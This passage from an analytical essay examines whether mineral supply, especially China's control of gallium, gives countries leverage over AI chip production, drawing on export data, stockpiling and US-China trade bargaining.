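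Mineral-producing countries seem to have little bargaining power over AI. Congo's greatest leverage is in cobalt, which accelerators barely use, and it can't withhold the coltan from a mine that M23 holds. It has more to gain by bargaining with AI companies over copper, electricity and investment than by threatening to cut off their chip supply.

### Does China hold a veto?

Powers-Riggs and colleagues give the best evidence that mineral supply can slow or steer AI development. China produces 99 per cent of the world's new gallium, and they see no immediate alternative. Chinese officials can withhold it without an announcement by leaving export applications unanswered. AXT, the wafer maker, reported that it generally received permits to export to Asia and Europe, but that officials had approved none for gallium arsenide sales to the United States.

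Akimitsu's argument about availability strengthens this case. If a cheap input is essential and one country makes nearly all of it, that country can stop production of goods worth thousands of times more. Few buyers will have prepared, because managers rarely think about an input that costs so little.

Withholding gallium would give China a veto over AI only if the shortage stopped the supply of accelerators or the equipment around them, and if stocks, smuggling, recycling and redesign all failed at once. They didn't fail in 2025. China also didn't cut off finished parts, which would have hurt its own manufacturers. The evidence suggests only that China can delay some components, especially lasers and purified materials, and make them more expensive for a year or two.

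Akimitsu also provides the best argument that this power will shrink. A study Akimitsu cites estimated that existing bauxite and zinc operations could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces. For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less geographically concentrated than mining, and mining is less concentrated than refining. On this view, China dominates because it built mines and refineries, which other countries can also build.

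How soon buyers outside China could do without most Chinese gallium depends on how much they use. Suppose they need 300 tonnes a year, about a third of world output. If Chinese exports again fell by 94 per cent, they would get 18 tonnes from China, plus 200 from the plants planned in Louisiana, Greece and Western Australia once those were running. They would be 27 per cent short, which the recycling and savings assumed earlier would cover. If they need 450 tonnes, they would be 50 per cent short, and a six-month stock would last two and a half years, compared with nine months without the new plants.

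This will not happen by itself, because many of the new projects would lose their investors if China allowed enough metal exports to keep prices moderate. China's leverage shrinks when it restricts exports enough to frighten governments into paying for alternatives, as it probably did in 2025.

### Bargaining over chips

Mineral controls are useful in negotiations partly because nobody outside Beijing knows exactly when they are in force. After the October 2025 truce, the White House announced the "de facto removal" of every control imposed since 2023, although China had kept its licence requirement. Official American figures for 2025 show only one shipment from China after March, of about 3 kilograms, but smugglers brought in more under false labels.

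Powers-Riggs and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the delay: a backlog of applications, worry about military use, a wish to favour Chinese chipmakers, and bargaining. They find the backlog explanation less convincing as time passes. Trade data can't distinguish between the other three, because each would produce the same low exports. China's public account is friendlier. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy in Beijing, told the Global Times that the latest suspension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The suspension lasts only two months, so both governments will soon be able to threaten each other again.

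There is some evidence that the threat of Chinese mineral restrictions restrains Washington, which suspended its Affiliates Rule to get a pause in China's October 2025 rules. But those rules threatened car makers and arms makers across the world, and AI hardware was a small part of what was at stake. Washington did not withdraw its older limits on chips and chipmaking equipment in response to China's 2024 gallium ban, which was more closely tied to the chip dispute.

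The threat also encourages both sides to prepare for a break. In the formula above, a country that doubles its stock doubles the time it can hold out, so it has less to fear from retaliation when it tightens its own controls. The other side can't easily tell a cautious stockpile from preparation for a fight. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China was stockpiling chipmaking equipment and materials before American controls took effect. The United States is now filling its own stockpile, Project Vault.

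Hoarding can destabilise a small market even when no government cuts supply. Tantalum cost $145 a pound in April 2012, which TTI's analyst attributes partly to panic buying of certified ore after the American conflict minerals law. By mid-2016 the price had fallen to about $55. Such a collapse can bankrupt new mines meant to make supply safer, as happened to Molycorp.

Sastry and colleagues report a similar worry that American chip controls hastened China's efforts to make its own chips, and the reply that China was already working towards this well before 2022. That reply is weaker for China's gallium restrictions, because Western governments had mostly ignored the metal until then. Dependence on minerals may also be easier to escape than dependence on chips, because building an EUV lithography machine took decades and billions of dollars, while recovering gallium mostly takes resin beds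 and a guaranteed price.

If both countries succeed in building separate supply chains, neither will be able to cut off the other's supplies, and trade disputes will be less likely to cause sudden shortages. But chip production will also lose the concentration that makes it governable. A future agreement to limit or monitor the largest AI systems would be harder to enforce if China no longer needed foreign chips or chipmaking machines.
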